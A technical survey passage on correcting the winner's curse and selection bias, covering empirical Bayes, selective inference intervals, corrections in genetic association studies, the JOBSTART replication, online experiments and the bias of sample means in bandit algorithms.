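Efron's method models f, the density of the estimates, but an analyst can instead model g, the density of the true values. One way is to list many possible true values, find the weights that make the observed estimates most likely, and use those weights as the prior in Bayes' rule.

Modelling f is simpler, but a fitted curve may not correspond to any possible prior. Under a real prior, a higher estimate never has a lower posterior mean, because the posterior mean rises with x at a rate equal to the posterior variance divided by σ². A fitted curve can violate this. Suppose the errors have variance 1, but the estimates happen to look normal with mean 0 and variance 0.8. Tweedie's formula then changes an estimate of 2 to 2 − 2/0.8 = −0.5 and an estimate of 3 to −0.75. The positive-part James-Stein rule prevents this same failure.

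Modelling g avoids such contradictions and gives a whole posterior distribution for each option, not just a mean. But very different priors can produce nearly identical distributions of estimates. If half the options are worth 0.3 and half −0.3, the density of the estimates is within 0.001 of what a normal prior with standard deviation 0.3 would produce. Yet the share of options worth more than 0.5 is 5% under the normal prior and zero under the two-point prior. The data are hardly enough to distinguish the two, so the estimated share depends on which priors the analyst allows. The choice matters less for the posterior mean, which for an estimate of 4 is 0.33 under the normal prior and 0.25 under the two-point prior.

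### Dawid's paradox

In 1994 Philip Dawid argued that Bayesians don't need to correct for selection. A posterior distribution already takes all the data into account, and the data determine which option has the highest estimate, so learning that an analyst chose it for that reason adds nothing. Dawid concluded, in a passage that García Rasines quotes, that "for a Bayesian, the face-value approach is fully valid". Smith and Winkler's proof of zero expected disappointment relies on the same reasoning.

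A Bayesian with a flat prior (all values equally likely) leaves the estimates uncorrected, and so overestimates the winner of ten equally good options by 1.54 standard errors on average. The 95% interval for the winner contains its true value only 78% of the time. With a thousand such options, it would almost never contain it. Dawid's argument doesn't prevent this error, because it shows only that the posterior follows from the prior and the data, not that the prior is right.

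The argument does hold if the prior describes the options being compared. Suppose ten options have true values drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The raw winning estimate is 1.09 too high on average, while the winner's posterior mean under this prior is right on average and its 95% interval contains the true value 95% of the time. van Zwet and Cator prove a related result for results selected because they exceed a threshold. As the threshold rises, the raw estimates increasingly exaggerate the size of the effects, while the average error in the size of the posterior means disappears.

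Stephen Senn's 2008 reply to Dawid also focused on the choice of prior. With a prior for a group of similar drugs, for instance, the other drugs' results can lower the estimate for the best-looking one, which can't happen if each drug has a separate flat prior. García Rasines adds that a flat prior isn't neutral when there is selection, because it puts most of its weight on true values so large that the option would have been selected anyway and no correction is needed.

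As with posterior means, a correct prior guarantees the accuracy of intervals only on average. In one of García Rasines's examples, true values have a standard normal distribution, errors have a variance of 0.2, and the analyst reports a 90% interval only if the estimate is positive. Across all reported options, 90% of the intervals contain the true value. But if an option's true value is −1, a reported interval never contains it, because every positive estimate gives an interval entirely above −1. Such an option gets a positive estimate only about 1% of the time, so it hardly affects the average.

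Daniel Yekutieli argued in 2012 that whether a Bayesian should correct for selection depends on how the selection happened. García Rasines illustrates this with university admissions based on an exam. If each student has their own ability, and the university wants to know the abilities of those it admitted, the usual posterior is correct. Able students are more likely to be admitted, and this exactly cancels the correction for seeing only high grades. But if the university wants to know the average ability at a school from the grades of admitted students alone, the posterior needs correcting, because that average is fixed whichever grades are selected. The corrected posterior is the usual one divided by the probability of selection at each possible value of the average, then rescaled.

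The difference can be large. Suppose the prior is standard normal, the error has standard deviation 1, and only positive estimates are reported. A reported estimate of 0.1 gives a posterior mean of 0.05 if every option has its own true value. If researchers instead repeat a study of one fixed true value until the estimate is positive, the posterior mean is −0.58, because a higher true value would probably have produced a higher estimate. Someone comparing many projects is usually in the first situation, while a laboratory that repeats one experiment until it works is in the second.

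García Rasines describes a 2022 method by Woody, Padilla and Scott that constructs intervals with guaranteed coverage for selected options and uses the estimated prior only to shorten them. A poor estimate of the prior would therefore make the intervals longer without affecting their guaranteed coverage. In an example where only a tenth of the options had any effect, the method's 90% intervals were 12% shorter on average than standard ones with the same guarantee.

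### Genetic association studies

Genetics provides some of the best evidence on how these corrections perform. A genome-wide association study tests up to millions of genetic variants for a link with a trait such as height, and usually reports those with a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸. Forde, Hemani and Ferguson (2023), in *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse*, compared four kinds of correction that need only the published estimates and standard errors:

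- Conditional likelihood corrects each significant variant separately, allowing for the fact that its result had to pass the threshold.
- Empirical Bayes applies Tweedie's formula to the results for all the variants.
- The p-value method, called FIQT, adjusts every p-value for the number of tests and converts it back into an estimate. If a variant is 5 standard errors from zero and ranks 100th out of a million, it ends up at 2.8. If it ranks 10,000th, it ends up at 4.0, because so many strong results suggest that most are real.
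- The bootstrap, which was new, adds fresh noise to all the estimates and ranks them again. The amount by which the new top estimates exceed their old values shows roughly how much to subtract.

The researchers first simulated studies of a million variants with 30,000 or 300,000 participants. The bootstrap reduced the root mean squared error for significant variants by 15% on average. Conditional likelihood was often less accurate than no correction, because it lowered results just above the threshold too much and increased the variance.

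They then used real data on body mass index (BMI), type 2 diabetes and height from the UK Biobank, a large health database. For each trait they divided about 333,000 people into two halves, used one half to find significant variants, and compared the corrected estimates with those from the other half. They then swapped the halves and repeated the test. The table shows the mean squared error in units of 0.00001, after subtracting the noise in the comparison estimates, which can make a figure negative.

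| Data | No correction | Conditional likelihood | Empirical Bayes, original | Empirical Bayes, shape-constrained | Bootstrap | FIQT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMI 1 | 65 | 167 | 36 | 33 | 33 | 39 |
| BMI 2 | 148 | 162 | 58 | 58 | 57 | 56 |
| Height 1 | 142 | 457 | 109 | 116 | 111 | 115 |
| Height 2 | 206 | 408 | 146 | 141 | 148 | 149 |
| Diabetes 1 | 641 | 811 | 2,354 | 719 | 1,964 | 2,390 |
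| Diabetes 2 | 358 | 217 | 371 | 252 | −40 | −130 |

The conditional-likelihood column shows results for the simplest of three versions. The other two did worse in the first diabetes test and better in the remaining five. The shape-constrained version of empirical Bayes forces the fitted density to fall steadily away from its peak.

For BMI and height, the bootstrap reduced the error by 40% on average, and the empirical Bayes methods and FIQT did about as well. But in the first diabetes test, every correction increased the error, and three more than tripled it. Only 31 variants were significant, and because neighbouring variants are strongly correlated, these represented just one or two independent signals. By chance, the first half of the data had underestimated them. The second half gave larger estimates for 29 of the 31, so shrinking moved those estimates further from the truth. A correction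 that is right on average can easily make the estimates in a single case worse. Forde and colleagues suggest using these methods only with at least 30 independent significant signals.

Which method is best depends on which tests are included. The bootstrap's 40% figure excludes both diabetes tests. Across all six tests, two modified versions of empirical Bayes did best, with average improvements of more than 29%. Forde and colleagues conclude that none of the three methods, empirical Bayes, the bootstrap and FIQT, is clearly best. With a looser threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁴, which selected thousands of variants for each trait, all three reduced the error by 65% to 70% on average, even for diabetes.

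Researchers can also correct twice by mistake. Some combine many genetic variants into a score that predicts a person's risk of disease. One method multiplied an estimate of each variant's effect, based on Tweedie's formula, by the probability that the variant has any effect. *Leveraging effect size distributions to improve polygenic risk scores* explains that the formula already includes this probability. If a variant has a 40% chance of having an effect, and an expected effect of 3 if it does, the posterior mean is 1.2. Multiplying by 40% again lowers it to 0.48.

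### Dependent estimates

Correlated variants also cause problems for Tweedie's formula. A cluster of them can create a false peak at the far end of the density, and the formula raises estimates just below a peak.

Errors that all the options share cause overcorrection instead. Suppose the true values and the errors are both normal with a standard deviation of 1, and every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5. Half of the error variance is common to all the options, so the estimates within one large data set have a variance of 1.5 instead of 2. With the full error variance of 1, Tweedie's formula would reduce an estimate from 3 above the average to 1 above it. The correct figure is 2 above, which the formula gives if one uses only the error variance that the options don't share.

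Tan, Simon and Witten (2014), in *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation Under Dependence*, calculate the error from ignoring such correlation when all the options are equally good. Correlation multiplies the bias at every rank, not only the winner's, by the earlier factor of √(1−ρ), where ρ is the correlation. If ρ is 0.75, the winner's estimate among ten options is too high by 0.77 standard errors, and subtracting the usual 1.54 makes it too low by 0.77. Their formulas imply that correcting every estimate as though the errors were independent gives the same total squared error as no correction at this correlation, and a larger total at higher correlations.

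They recommend a bootstrap that resamples people from the original data and recalculates all the estimates for each sample. Each person's measurements stay together, so the new estimates have roughly the same correlations as the old ones, and the researchers don't need to model those correlations. This requires individual data, which published genetic studies often don't provide.

In its simplest form, Tweedie's formula also requires normally distributed errors, but small studies often produce t-statistics, which have heavier tails. Efron converted each t-statistic to the normal value with the same tail probability. Hayashi's 2025 paper, a revised version of one published in Japanese in 2017, extends this to Bayesian models by converting posterior probabilities in the same way. The method looked accurate in histograms of simulated data with 1,000 comparisons, but the paper doesn't report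 the average error for the largest estimates.

The conversion is also hardest for those estimates. Analysts usually estimate posterior probabilities by simulation, and with 10,000 draws the smallest probability above zero they can get is 0.0001. No finite score can then be more than 3.72 standard deviations from zero, while a significant result in a genome-wide study has to be at least 5.45 away. Hayashi therefore divides each option's posterior median by a measure of spread based on the middle of the distribution, which gives usable scores even for extreme results.

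## Selective inference and sample splitting for the chosen option, from 2014

The corrections in the previous section need a prior, and an analyst with three unrelated options has almost nothing to estimate one from. Other methods, which statisticians call selective inference, work without a prior. They are designed to give an estimate of the chosen option's value that is right on average, or an interval that contains that value 95% of the time, whatever the options' true values are.

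### Choosing with one half of the data

The simplest method is sample splitting, which uses the first half of the data to choose an option and the second half to estimate that option's value. The second half had no influence on the choice, so the estimate is unbiased for the chosen option and an ordinary 95% interval around it is valid. The double estimator from reinforcement learning works similarly but has a different target.

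Fithian, Sun and Taylor (2014), in *Optimal Inference After Model Selection*, trace sample splitting back to at least 1975. They note that geneticists usually find promising variants in one group of people, then try to confirm them in a separate group.

Splitting the data makes the choice less reliable and the estimate less precise. Suppose two options differ by 1, and each estimate would have a standard error of 1 if it used all the data. Choosing on all the data finds the better option 76% of the time, while choosing on half finds it 69%, so average regret rises from 0.24 to 0.31. The 95% interval widens from 1.96 on either side of the estimate to 2.77, because only half the data are left for measuring the winner.

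Sample splitting also requires two independent parts of the data. Measurements taken close together in time may not be independent, and an analyst with only one published estimate per option has no data to split.

### Splitting a single estimate by adding noise

If the error of an estimate is normal with a known standard deviation σ, an analyst can still split it. Statisticians call this data thinning or data fission. Let x be the estimate and z a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The analyst computes

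score for choosing = x + γz, score for valuing = x − z/γ,

where γ is a positive number. Both scores average to the true value. The noise enters them with opposite signs, which gives their errors a covariance of σ² − σ² = 0, and normal errors with zero covariance are independent. The analyst does this for every option, picks the highest choosing score, and reports that option's valuing score.

With γ = 1, both scores have an error of 1.41σ, the same as if the analyst had split the original data in half. A smaller γ makes the choosing score more accurate and the valuing score less accurate. With γ = 0.5, their errors are 1.12σ and 2.24σ. For counts that follow a Poisson distribution, tossing a coin to assign each event to one of two groups has the same effect as γ = 1.

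The method depends on knowing σ. Suppose ten options are equally good and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, but the analyst adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.8. With γ = 1, the two scores are positively correlated, and the winner's valuing score is still 0.43 too high on average, compared with 1.54 for the raw estimate.

*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) argues that adding noise lowers the quality of the option selected, as splitting the data does. Two analysts with the same data may also pick different options because they draw different noise.

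### Conditioning on the choice

Fithian and colleagues argue that splitting discards more information than necessary. Their principle is that "the answer must be valid, given that the question was asked." Suppose researchers test an effect only if its estimate is more than 1 standard error from zero. If the true effect is zero, the usual 5% test, with its cutoff of 1.96, will reject zero in 16% of the cases they test. Raising the cutoff to 2.41 restores the error rate to 5% among those cases without setting any data aside.

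The same approach gives confidence intervals. If an analyst reports an estimate only when it exceeds 3, an estimate of 8 needs almost no correction, because an option that good would nearly always have produced an estimate above 3. The interval for an estimate of 3.1 is longer and centred well below 3.1.

Fithian and colleagues then add a second, independent measurement that played no part in the selection. Sample splitting would use only this measurement. If the true value is far above 3, the resulting interval is about 41% longer than necessary, because it leaves out the first measurement, which was hardly biased. They prove that tests based on sample splitting are inadmissible under fairly general conditions, meaning that another test with the same error rate is never less powerful and is sometimes more powerful.

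For the highest of several independent estimates, the cutoff is the runner-up's estimate, r. Once r is fixed, the winner's estimate x follows a normal distribution truncated at r, with everything below r removed. The only unknown left is the winner's true value. The median-unbiased estimate, which is too high exactly as often as it is too low, is the number m that solves

(1 − Φ((x − m)/σ)) / (1 − Φ((r − m)/σ)) = 1/2.

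Suppose the two best estimates are 1.2 and 1.0, each with a standard error of 1. The solution is about −2.1. An option worth −2.1 would hardly ever get an estimate above 1.0, but half of the estimates that did exceed 1.0 would be below 1.2. The table shows how the correction changes with the winner's lead when the winner's estimate stays at 1.2. Without a correction, the 95% interval would run from −0.8 to 3.2.

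| Lead over the runner-up | Median-unbiased estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −5.6 | −35.7 to 2.2 |
| 0.2 | −2.1 | −17.3 to 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −6.3 to 3.0 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | −2.7 to 3.1 |
| 2.0 | 1.2 | −1.2 to 3.2 |

These estimates are too high half the time, as intended, but they are useless as forecasts when the chosen option barely leads the runner-up. For small leads, the deduction is about 0.69 divided by the lead, so halving the lead doubles the deduction. Leads close to zero are common enough that the average deduction is infinite.

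The extreme figures also depend on the far tail of the normal distribution. The lower limit of −17.3 assumes that the normal curve is accurate 18 standard errors from its centre. Fithian and colleagues warn that an estimate's distribution can be close to normal overall but far from a truncated normal after strict selection.

Much of the trouble comes from treating the runner-up's estimate as fixed. In one of their examples, two measurements with errors of standard deviation 1 come out at 2.9 and 2.5, and the analyst tests whether the larger one's true value is zero. With the smaller measurement fixed at 2.5, a result of 2.9 is unremarkable, with a p-value of 0.30. If the analyst instead assumes that the smaller one's true value is zero, its estimate need not be fixed, and the p-value falls to 0.007. But this second test can mislead if the assumption is wrong.

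### Projection and hybrid intervals

Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2018), in *Inference on Winners*, compared the conditional interval with two alternatives. One, the projection interval, computes an interval for every option, wide enough that all of them contain their true values at once 95% of the time, and then reports the winner's. With independent errors, it extends 2.24 standard errors either side of the estimate for two options, 2.8 for ten and 3.28 for fifty. It is valid for any method of choosing, but it is no narrower when the winner is obvious.

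Their hybrid interval combines the two methods. The analyst first computes a 99.5% projection interval, then conditions on the option having won and on its true value lying inside that interval. This second step uses a level of about 95.5% to make up for the 0.5% of cases in which the true value lies outside. The final interval can't extend beyond the projection interval, so a near tie can't push the lower limit down to −17.

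For two options with estimates of 1.2 and 1.0, the methods give:

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.2 | −0.8 to 3.2 |
| Conditional | −2.1 | −17.3 to 2.7 |
| Projection | 1.2 | −1.0 to 3.4 |
| Hybrid | −1.4 | −1.8 to 2.7 |

The hybrid method improves the interval much more than the estimate. An estimate of −1.4 is still hard to believe when both options scored at least 1.0. When one option clearly wins, the hybrid interval extends at most 2.00 standard errors on either side, close to the usual 1.96.

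### The JOBSTART replication

Andrews and colleagues applied these methods to JOBSTART, a US training programme for high-school dropouts that ran at 13 sites between 1985 and 1988. At 12 of them, the effects on earnings were small and statistically insignificant. At the 13th, the Center for Employment Training in San Jose, the programme raised participants' earnings over the third and fourth years by $6,547. The Department of Labor then tried to reproduce the San Jose programme at 12 other sites, where it reduced earnings by an estimated $1,135. At the four sites that had copied the programme most faithfully, the estimated reduction was $1,556.

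The winner's curse could plausibly have caused a large disappointment here. Andrews and colleagues simulated 13 sites whose true effects varied by a realistic amount. The winning estimate was too high nearly 90% of the time, with a median bias of almost $2,000. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true effect less than 82% of the time.

But the actual corrections were tiny:

| Method | Estimate for San Jose | 95% interval |
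|---|---|---|
| No correction | $6,547 | $3,615 to $9,479 |
| Conditional | $6,544 | $3,485 to $9,478 |
| Projection | $6,547 | $2,232 to $10,862 |
| Hybrid | $6,545 | $3,420 to $9,538 |

The runner-up, Atlanta, had an estimate of $2,093, three standard errors below San Jose's. The gap was so large that requiring San Jose to beat Atlanta hardly restricted San Jose's estimate. After also allowing for noise in the new study, the hybrid method predicted a replication result between $2,531 and $10,529 for all 12 sites, and between $520 and $12,556 for the four faithful ones. Both actual results were below their predicted ranges, so Andrews and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse alone can't explain the failure. San Jose's close ties to local employers, for instance, may have been hard to copy.

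The original report gave significance levels for the sites but no standard errors, so Andrews and colleagues estimated the standard errors from other results in the report, under restrictive assumptions. The conclusion would change only if the standard errors were at least 1.72 times as large as these estimates. San Jose's result would then not be significant at the 1% level, but the original report said it was.

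Shrinkage with a normal prior gives a very different estimate. The 13 estimates suggest that true effects vary around an average of $776 with a standard deviation of about $1,160. The known-prior formula then lowers San Jose's estimate to about $2,950. With this estimate, the result for all 12 sites would still be surprisingly low, 2.5 standard deviations below the forecast, but the result for the four faithful sites would be only 1.6 below. However, 13 sites are too few to show whether a normal prior allows enough for one outstanding site. A separate trial of training for single mothers also found large benefits in San Jose, which is a reason to shrink its estimate less.

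In the same simulations, splitting the sample and choosing a site on half the data lowered the chosen site's average true effect by $514, or more than a quarter.

The conditional method did worse in an application with many close contenders. For each of 50 US metropolitan areas, Andrews and colleagues picked the top third of neighbourhoods by estimated income mobility for poor children. The average advantage of these neighbourhoods was 12.3 percentile points of adult income by the uncorrected estimates, 10.3 by the hybrid estimates and 8.2 by the conditional estimates. The conditional intervals were on average about six times as wide as the hybrid intervals, and they included zero in 22 areas, whereas no hybrid interval did. In simulations based on these data, 95% empirical Bayes intervals with a normal prior contained the true value only 1% of the time in some areas and just over 80% of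 the time in others.

### Ignoring options that had no chance

Projection intervals allow for every option, even those with no realistic chance of winning. In *Locally Simultaneous Inference*, Zrnic and Fithian (2022) proposed using a small part of the permitted error, such as 0.5 of the 5 percentage points, to identify the options that could plausibly have won. The analyst then uses the remaining 4.5 points to compute a projection interval for those options alone.

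If only three of 100 options are plausible winners, the interval extends 2.4 standard errors either side of the winner's estimate, instead of 3.5. In simulations, the locally simultaneous intervals became narrower as the true values moved apart, because fewer options were plausible winners. They also work for data that don't follow a normal distribution, as long as the analyst can bound the size of the errors, whereas exact conditional intervals require the analyst to know the distribution.

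Even with a single plausible winner, the interval is slightly wider than the ordinary one, because the analyst has already used part of the permitted error. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* criticises both this method and the hybrid one for that reason. Its method doesn't divide the permitted error in this way, and is most precise for the winner and close rivals.

### Online experiments

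Companies that run websites test many new features on random groups of users and launch the ones that do well. They often want to know the combined effect of everything they launched, a problem that Lee and Shen addressed in 2018. Adding up the launched features' estimates gives too high a total. If a feature has true effect v and standard error σ, and the company launches it when its estimate exceeds t, its expected contribution to the excess is

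σ · φ((t − v)/σ),

where φ is the standard normal density. This follows from averaging the error over all the cases in which the feature passes. Summing over all the features tested, including those that failed, gives the expected excess in the total.

The true effects are unknown, but the correction can use each feature's estimate in place of v. Suppose a company tests 100 features with a standard error of 1 each and launches those with estimates above 1.96. If the true effects have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the launched features' estimates add up to 21.6 on average, and their true effects to 10.8. The correction subtracts 12.1, which leaves 9.5. If no feature has any effect, the estimates add up to 5.8 on average, but the correction subtracts 10.8. In that case, noise moves many estimates closer to the launch threshold than the true effects are, so the correction overestimates the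 expected excess.

Berman and colleagues (2026) argue that the right correction depends on what the experimenter wants to know. They compared corrections on seven criteria: bias, mean squared error and interval coverage for the chosen option's value, the same three for the best option's value, and regret. No method was best on all seven.

One of the methods was cross-fitting, which repeats sample splitting with the halves swapped and averages the two results. When two options were equally good, cross-fitting had the least bias for both the chosen option's value and the best option's value. When they differed by a fifth of the standard deviation of individual outcomes, cross-fitting was still best for the chosen option's value, but a bootstrap correction was better for the best option's value. When they differed by four-fifths, leaving the estimate uncorrected was best for both. For low regret,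 the experimenter should pick the option with the highest estimate from the full data.

A calculation for two options with normal errors shows why. The table gives the average error, measured in standard errors, in estimating the true value of the option that looks best on the full data.

| Gap between true means | Highest estimate | Cross-fitting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.44 | −0.07 |
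| 2 | 0.21 | −0.16 |
| 3 | 0.06 | −0.15 |

The cross-fitting estimate is slightly too low because it values choices made from half the data, which are worse on average than the company's actual choice. The estimate is even further below the best option's value, as the earlier table for the double estimator showed.

Such advice is hard to apply because nobody knows the gap in advance. The gap in standard errors also depends on the number of users. A difference of a fifth of a standard deviation is one standard error with 25 users per version but ten with 2,500, at which point no correction is needed. Berman and colleagues suggest using knowledge of the setting. For example, a company that has already optimised its website can expect most new versions to make little difference.

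They also propose an interval that adapts to whether the options appear to be tied. In their simulations, it contained the true value as often as it should in every scenario, while the hybrid intervals were wider than necessary. But they prove its accuracy only when the true means stay fixed as the sample grows. Andrews and colleagues warn that a method with only this kind of guarantee can fail at any sample size if the gap between the options is small enough, and they prove that their own intervals don't have this weakness.

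### Valid for each winner, or for winners on average

Projection and hybrid intervals contain the winner's true value at least 95% of the time, averaged over all possible winners, but may contain it much less often when a particular option wins. Suppose one of two options is worse by three standard errors. It wins only 1.7% of the time, and when it does, the projection interval contains its true value only about three-quarters of the time, compared with 97.5% across all winners.

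Hoff and Tokdar (2025), in *Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups*, explain who should care about the difference. Suppose a county uses test scores to identify its worst school. The superintendent may be satisfied with intervals that are right 95% of the time over all the schools the county might identify, but the staff of a school will want 95% accuracy when their own school is identified.

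Hoff and Tokdar prove that, because of near ties, any interval meeting the second guarantee has infinite expected width. Such an interval must contain the truth at least 95% of the time, whatever the true values, the winner and the losing estimates. Suppose an option's true value is k standard errors below the runner-up's estimate, where k is large. If that option wins, its lead exceeds 3/k standard errors only about 5% of the time, so a valid interval can't reliably exclude this true value unless the lead is larger than that. The chance of a smaller lead declines only in proportion to 1/k. The expected width is the sum of such chances over all possible true values, and that sum is infinite.

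Hoff and Tokdar show that if an interval has exactly 95% coverage for each winner, whatever the true values, it must also have 95% coverage for almost every set of losing estimates. Requiring exact coverage only for each winner therefore doesn't allow a narrower interval.

Hoff and Tokdar settle for approximate coverage over a plausible range of true values. If the losers' true values were known, an interval could have exactly 95% coverage for each winner and a finite expected width. They approximate that interval by estimating the losers' values from the data with empirical Bayes. In their comparisons, coverage for individual winners was closer to 95% than with methods that guarantee 95% coverage only on average, but the intervals were wider.

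## Sample means that are too low after adaptive data collection, from 2013

A website that tests ten headlines can show each one to the same number of visitors, or it can send more visitors to the headlines that are doing well. A bandit algorithm does the second. It repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms after the levers of slot machines, records the result, and uses all the results so far to pick the next arm. Four common rules are:

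- Greedy draws the arm with the highest sample mean.
- ε-greedy does the same in most rounds, but in a small share of them it draws an arm at random.
- UCB adds a bonus for arms with few draws, as UCT does in tree search.
- Thompson sampling draws each arm with the posterior probability that it is the best one.

Under all four rules, an arm's sample mean tends to be too low. If an arm's early draws happen to be low, the algorithm draws it less often, so there is little new data to correct the mean. If they happen to be high, the algorithm draws the arm more often, and the new data pull the mean back down towards the true value.

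### One coin, two rules

Toss a fair coin, score 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and toss it again only after a 1. Half the time the first toss gives 0 and the mean stays at 0. Otherwise there is a second toss, and the mean is equally likely to be 1 or ½. The expected mean is

½ · 0 + ¼ · 1 + ¼ · ½ = 0.375.

If we instead toss again only after a 0, the expected mean is ½ · 1 + ¼ · ½ + ¼ · 0 = 0.625. The coin is fair in both cases, so the direction of the bias depends only on the rule for tossing again.

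Each toss is still unbiased. Under the first rule, a run has 1.5 tosses and 0.75 heads on average, so pooling the tosses from many runs would correctly give 0.5. The mean of a single run is biased because short runs tend to have a lower share of heads.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give a formula for this. Let N be the number of draws. The sample mean times N is the total score, and the expected total is the true mean times the expected N. Rearranging gives

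bias = −covariance(sample mean, N) / expected N.

In the first coin example, the covariance is 0.1875 and the expected N is 1.5, so the bias is −0.125. Under the second rule, the covariance is negative.

### From search advertising to a theorem

In *Estimation Bias in Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithms for Search Advertising*, Xu, Qin and Liu (2013) explained the negative bias informally. They studied a search engine that first learns click rates with a bandit algorithm and then auctions a single advertising slot. The winner's fee per click is the runner-up's bid times the runner-up's click rate, divided by the winner's own click rate. If two advertisers each bid €1 and have true click rates of 10% and 8%, the fee should be 80 cents. If the search engine underestimates the runner-up's rate as 7%, it charges only 70 cents.

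A longer learning phase may not solve this, because a good bandit algorithm shows the runner-up less and less often. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, the revenue loss could be large and persistent.

They also found a bias in the other direction. With three or more advertisers, the fee depends on the highest score among the winner's rivals, which has the usual upward bias of a maximum. The leading advertiser can then gain by bidding less during the learning phase. The algorithm shows the rivals more often, which makes their estimates less noisy and their highest score less inflated.

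Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, turned the informal argument into a theorem. It has two conditions:

- Exploit: if the algorithm would draw an arm with a given sample mean, it would also draw that arm if the mean were higher and everything else were the same.
- Independence of irrelevant options: when the algorithm doesn't draw an arm, that arm's results have no influence on which of the others it draws.

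Under these conditions, after any fixed number of rounds, no arm's sample mean is too high on average. An arm's sample mean is unbiased only if the arm's own results don't affect how often the algorithm draws it. With two arms, the first condition is enough. Greedy, ε-greedy and lil' UCB, a refined version of UCB, meet both conditions, and so does Thompson sampling in common settings.

In the simulations, each result had a standard deviation of 1. The true means were 1 and 0.75 with two arms and ranged from 0.25 to 1 with five arms.

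| Arms | Rounds | Greedy | ε-greedy | lil' UCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | −0.29 | −0.25 | −0.26 |
| 2 | 16 | −0.32 | −0.25 | −0.29 |
| 5 | 20 | −0.35 | −0.31 | −0.32 |
| 5 | 40 | −0.37 | −0.27 | −0.35 |

With two arms, the bias is at least as large as the difference between the arms. Thompson sampling had smaller biases, from −0.11 to −0.23, but Nie and colleagues ran it for more rounds, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

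The best arm's sample mean does not always have the smallest bias. The lil' UCB algorithm keeps sampling arms with few draws, so it eventually finds the best arm and estimates its mean well. The greedy algorithm can permanently stop sampling the best arm after a bad start, and the estimate for that arm then stays too low however long the algorithm runs.

### Sampling, stopping and choosing

Shin and colleagues objected that the theorem could give practitioners false comfort. It covers the case where the analyst picks both the arm and the number of rounds in advance. In practice, people often stop when the results look good and then report the best-looking arm, and both habits push the estimate up.

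If someone tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads, the proportion of heads is 1 divided by the number of tosses. This proportion averages 0.69, although the true probability is 0.5. Stopping after a lucky result leaves the sample mean too high, just as sampling an option less after unlucky results leaves its mean too low. An experimenter who compares a new product with an old one, and stops as soon as the new one is far enough ahead, overestimates the new product and underestimates the old one, and both errors make the measured lead too large.

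Shin and colleagues cover all three effects with one condition. Each result enters an arm's sample mean with a weight of 1/N, where N is the number of results from that arm. The weight counts as zero if the analyst reports a different arm. The reported mean is too low on average if raising one of the arm's results can never increase this weight, and too high if it can never decrease it. Drawing an arm more often after lucky results lowers the weight, while stopping sooner or choosing the arm because of those results raises it.

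Adaptive sampling can make every option's sample mean too low on average, while the best-looking option is still overestimated. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins once each, then tosses the one with the higher score again, or the first coin if they tie. By Nie and colleagues' formulas, each coin has a bias of −1/16, so each sample mean averages 0.4375. But the higher of the two means averages 0.6875 and the lower one 0.1875, so someone who reports only the coin with the higher mean overestimates it by 0.1875 on average.

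Adaptive drawing even reduces the overestimate here. If the third toss always went to the first coin, the higher mean would average 0.75. Giving the extra toss to the leader removes some, but not all, of the luck in its mean.

In longer experiments it isn't obvious which effect will be larger. When used to find the best arm, the lil' UCB algorithm stops once one arm has had far more draws than all the others combined, and reports that arm. Shin and colleagues proved that the reported arm's sample mean is too high on average, because if one of its results had been higher, the algorithm would still have reported it after at most as many draws of it. They expect other efficient methods for finding the best arm to behave similarly, but did not prove it.

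### How slowly the bias fades

Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, calculated the size of the negative bias in long experiments. They studied algorithms that draw the arm with the highest

sample mean + f/√n,

where n is the arm's number of draws so far and f grows slowly with the number of rounds, T. In the standard version, UCB1, f is √(2 ln T).

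Over time the algorithm keeps these scores roughly equal. If an arm's sample mean falls by one standard error, its bonus has to rise by the same amount, which requires its number of draws, n, to be lower by a fraction of about 2/f. A larger f therefore makes the number of draws less sensitive to luck.

When results have a standard deviation of 1, the sample mean of a clearly worse arm is too low by about 1/f standard errors on average. If two arms tie for best, each one's sample mean is too low by about 1/(2f) standard errors on average. With UCB1, these figures are 0.27 and 0.13 after a thousand rounds, and still 0.19 and 0.10 after a million. A single best arm has a much smaller bias.

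The bias is more surprising when the two arms are tied, because it is not negligible compared with the standard error even though each arm gets nearly half of all the draws. Someone using a one-sided test will conclude too often that such an arm falls short of a benchmark, and too rarely that it exceeds one. In two-sided tests, these two errors largely cancel.

More exploration reduces the bias but also lowers the reward. When at least one arm is worse than the best, total regret over the experiment grows like f² and the bias shrinks like 1/f, so halving the bias roughly quadruples the regret.

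### Remedies

A variant of the coin example allows an exact comparison of the remedies. A fair coin is tossed once, then tossed again with probability 0.9 if the first toss gave a 1, or with probability 0.1 if it gave a 0.

| Method | Average estimate | Mean squared error | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample mean | 0.40 | 0.19 | Only the results |
| Fresh data | 0.50 | 0.19 | Twice as many tosses |
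| Conditional likelihood | 0.34 | 0.20 | The drawing rule and a model of the results |
| Inverse-probability weights | 0.50 | 0.69 | The probability of each draw |
| The same, with weights capped at 5 | 0.44 | 0.29 | The probability of each draw, and a cap |
| Adaptive weights | 0.44 | 0.28 | The probability of each draw, and no drift over time |

Xu and colleagues suggested using fresh data, which is sample splitting done during the experiment. Whenever the algorithm draws an arm, the experimenter draws it again and records the second result in a separate log that the algorithm can't use. The experimenter doesn't need to understand the algorithm, but has to set up this log before the experiment starts.

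Conditional likelihood, a method from selective inference, picks the true value that makes the results most likely, given which draws the algorithm made. In this example it increases the bias, because it lowers the estimate when the coin had a second toss but can't raise the estimate when the only toss gave 0. It needs more data to work well.

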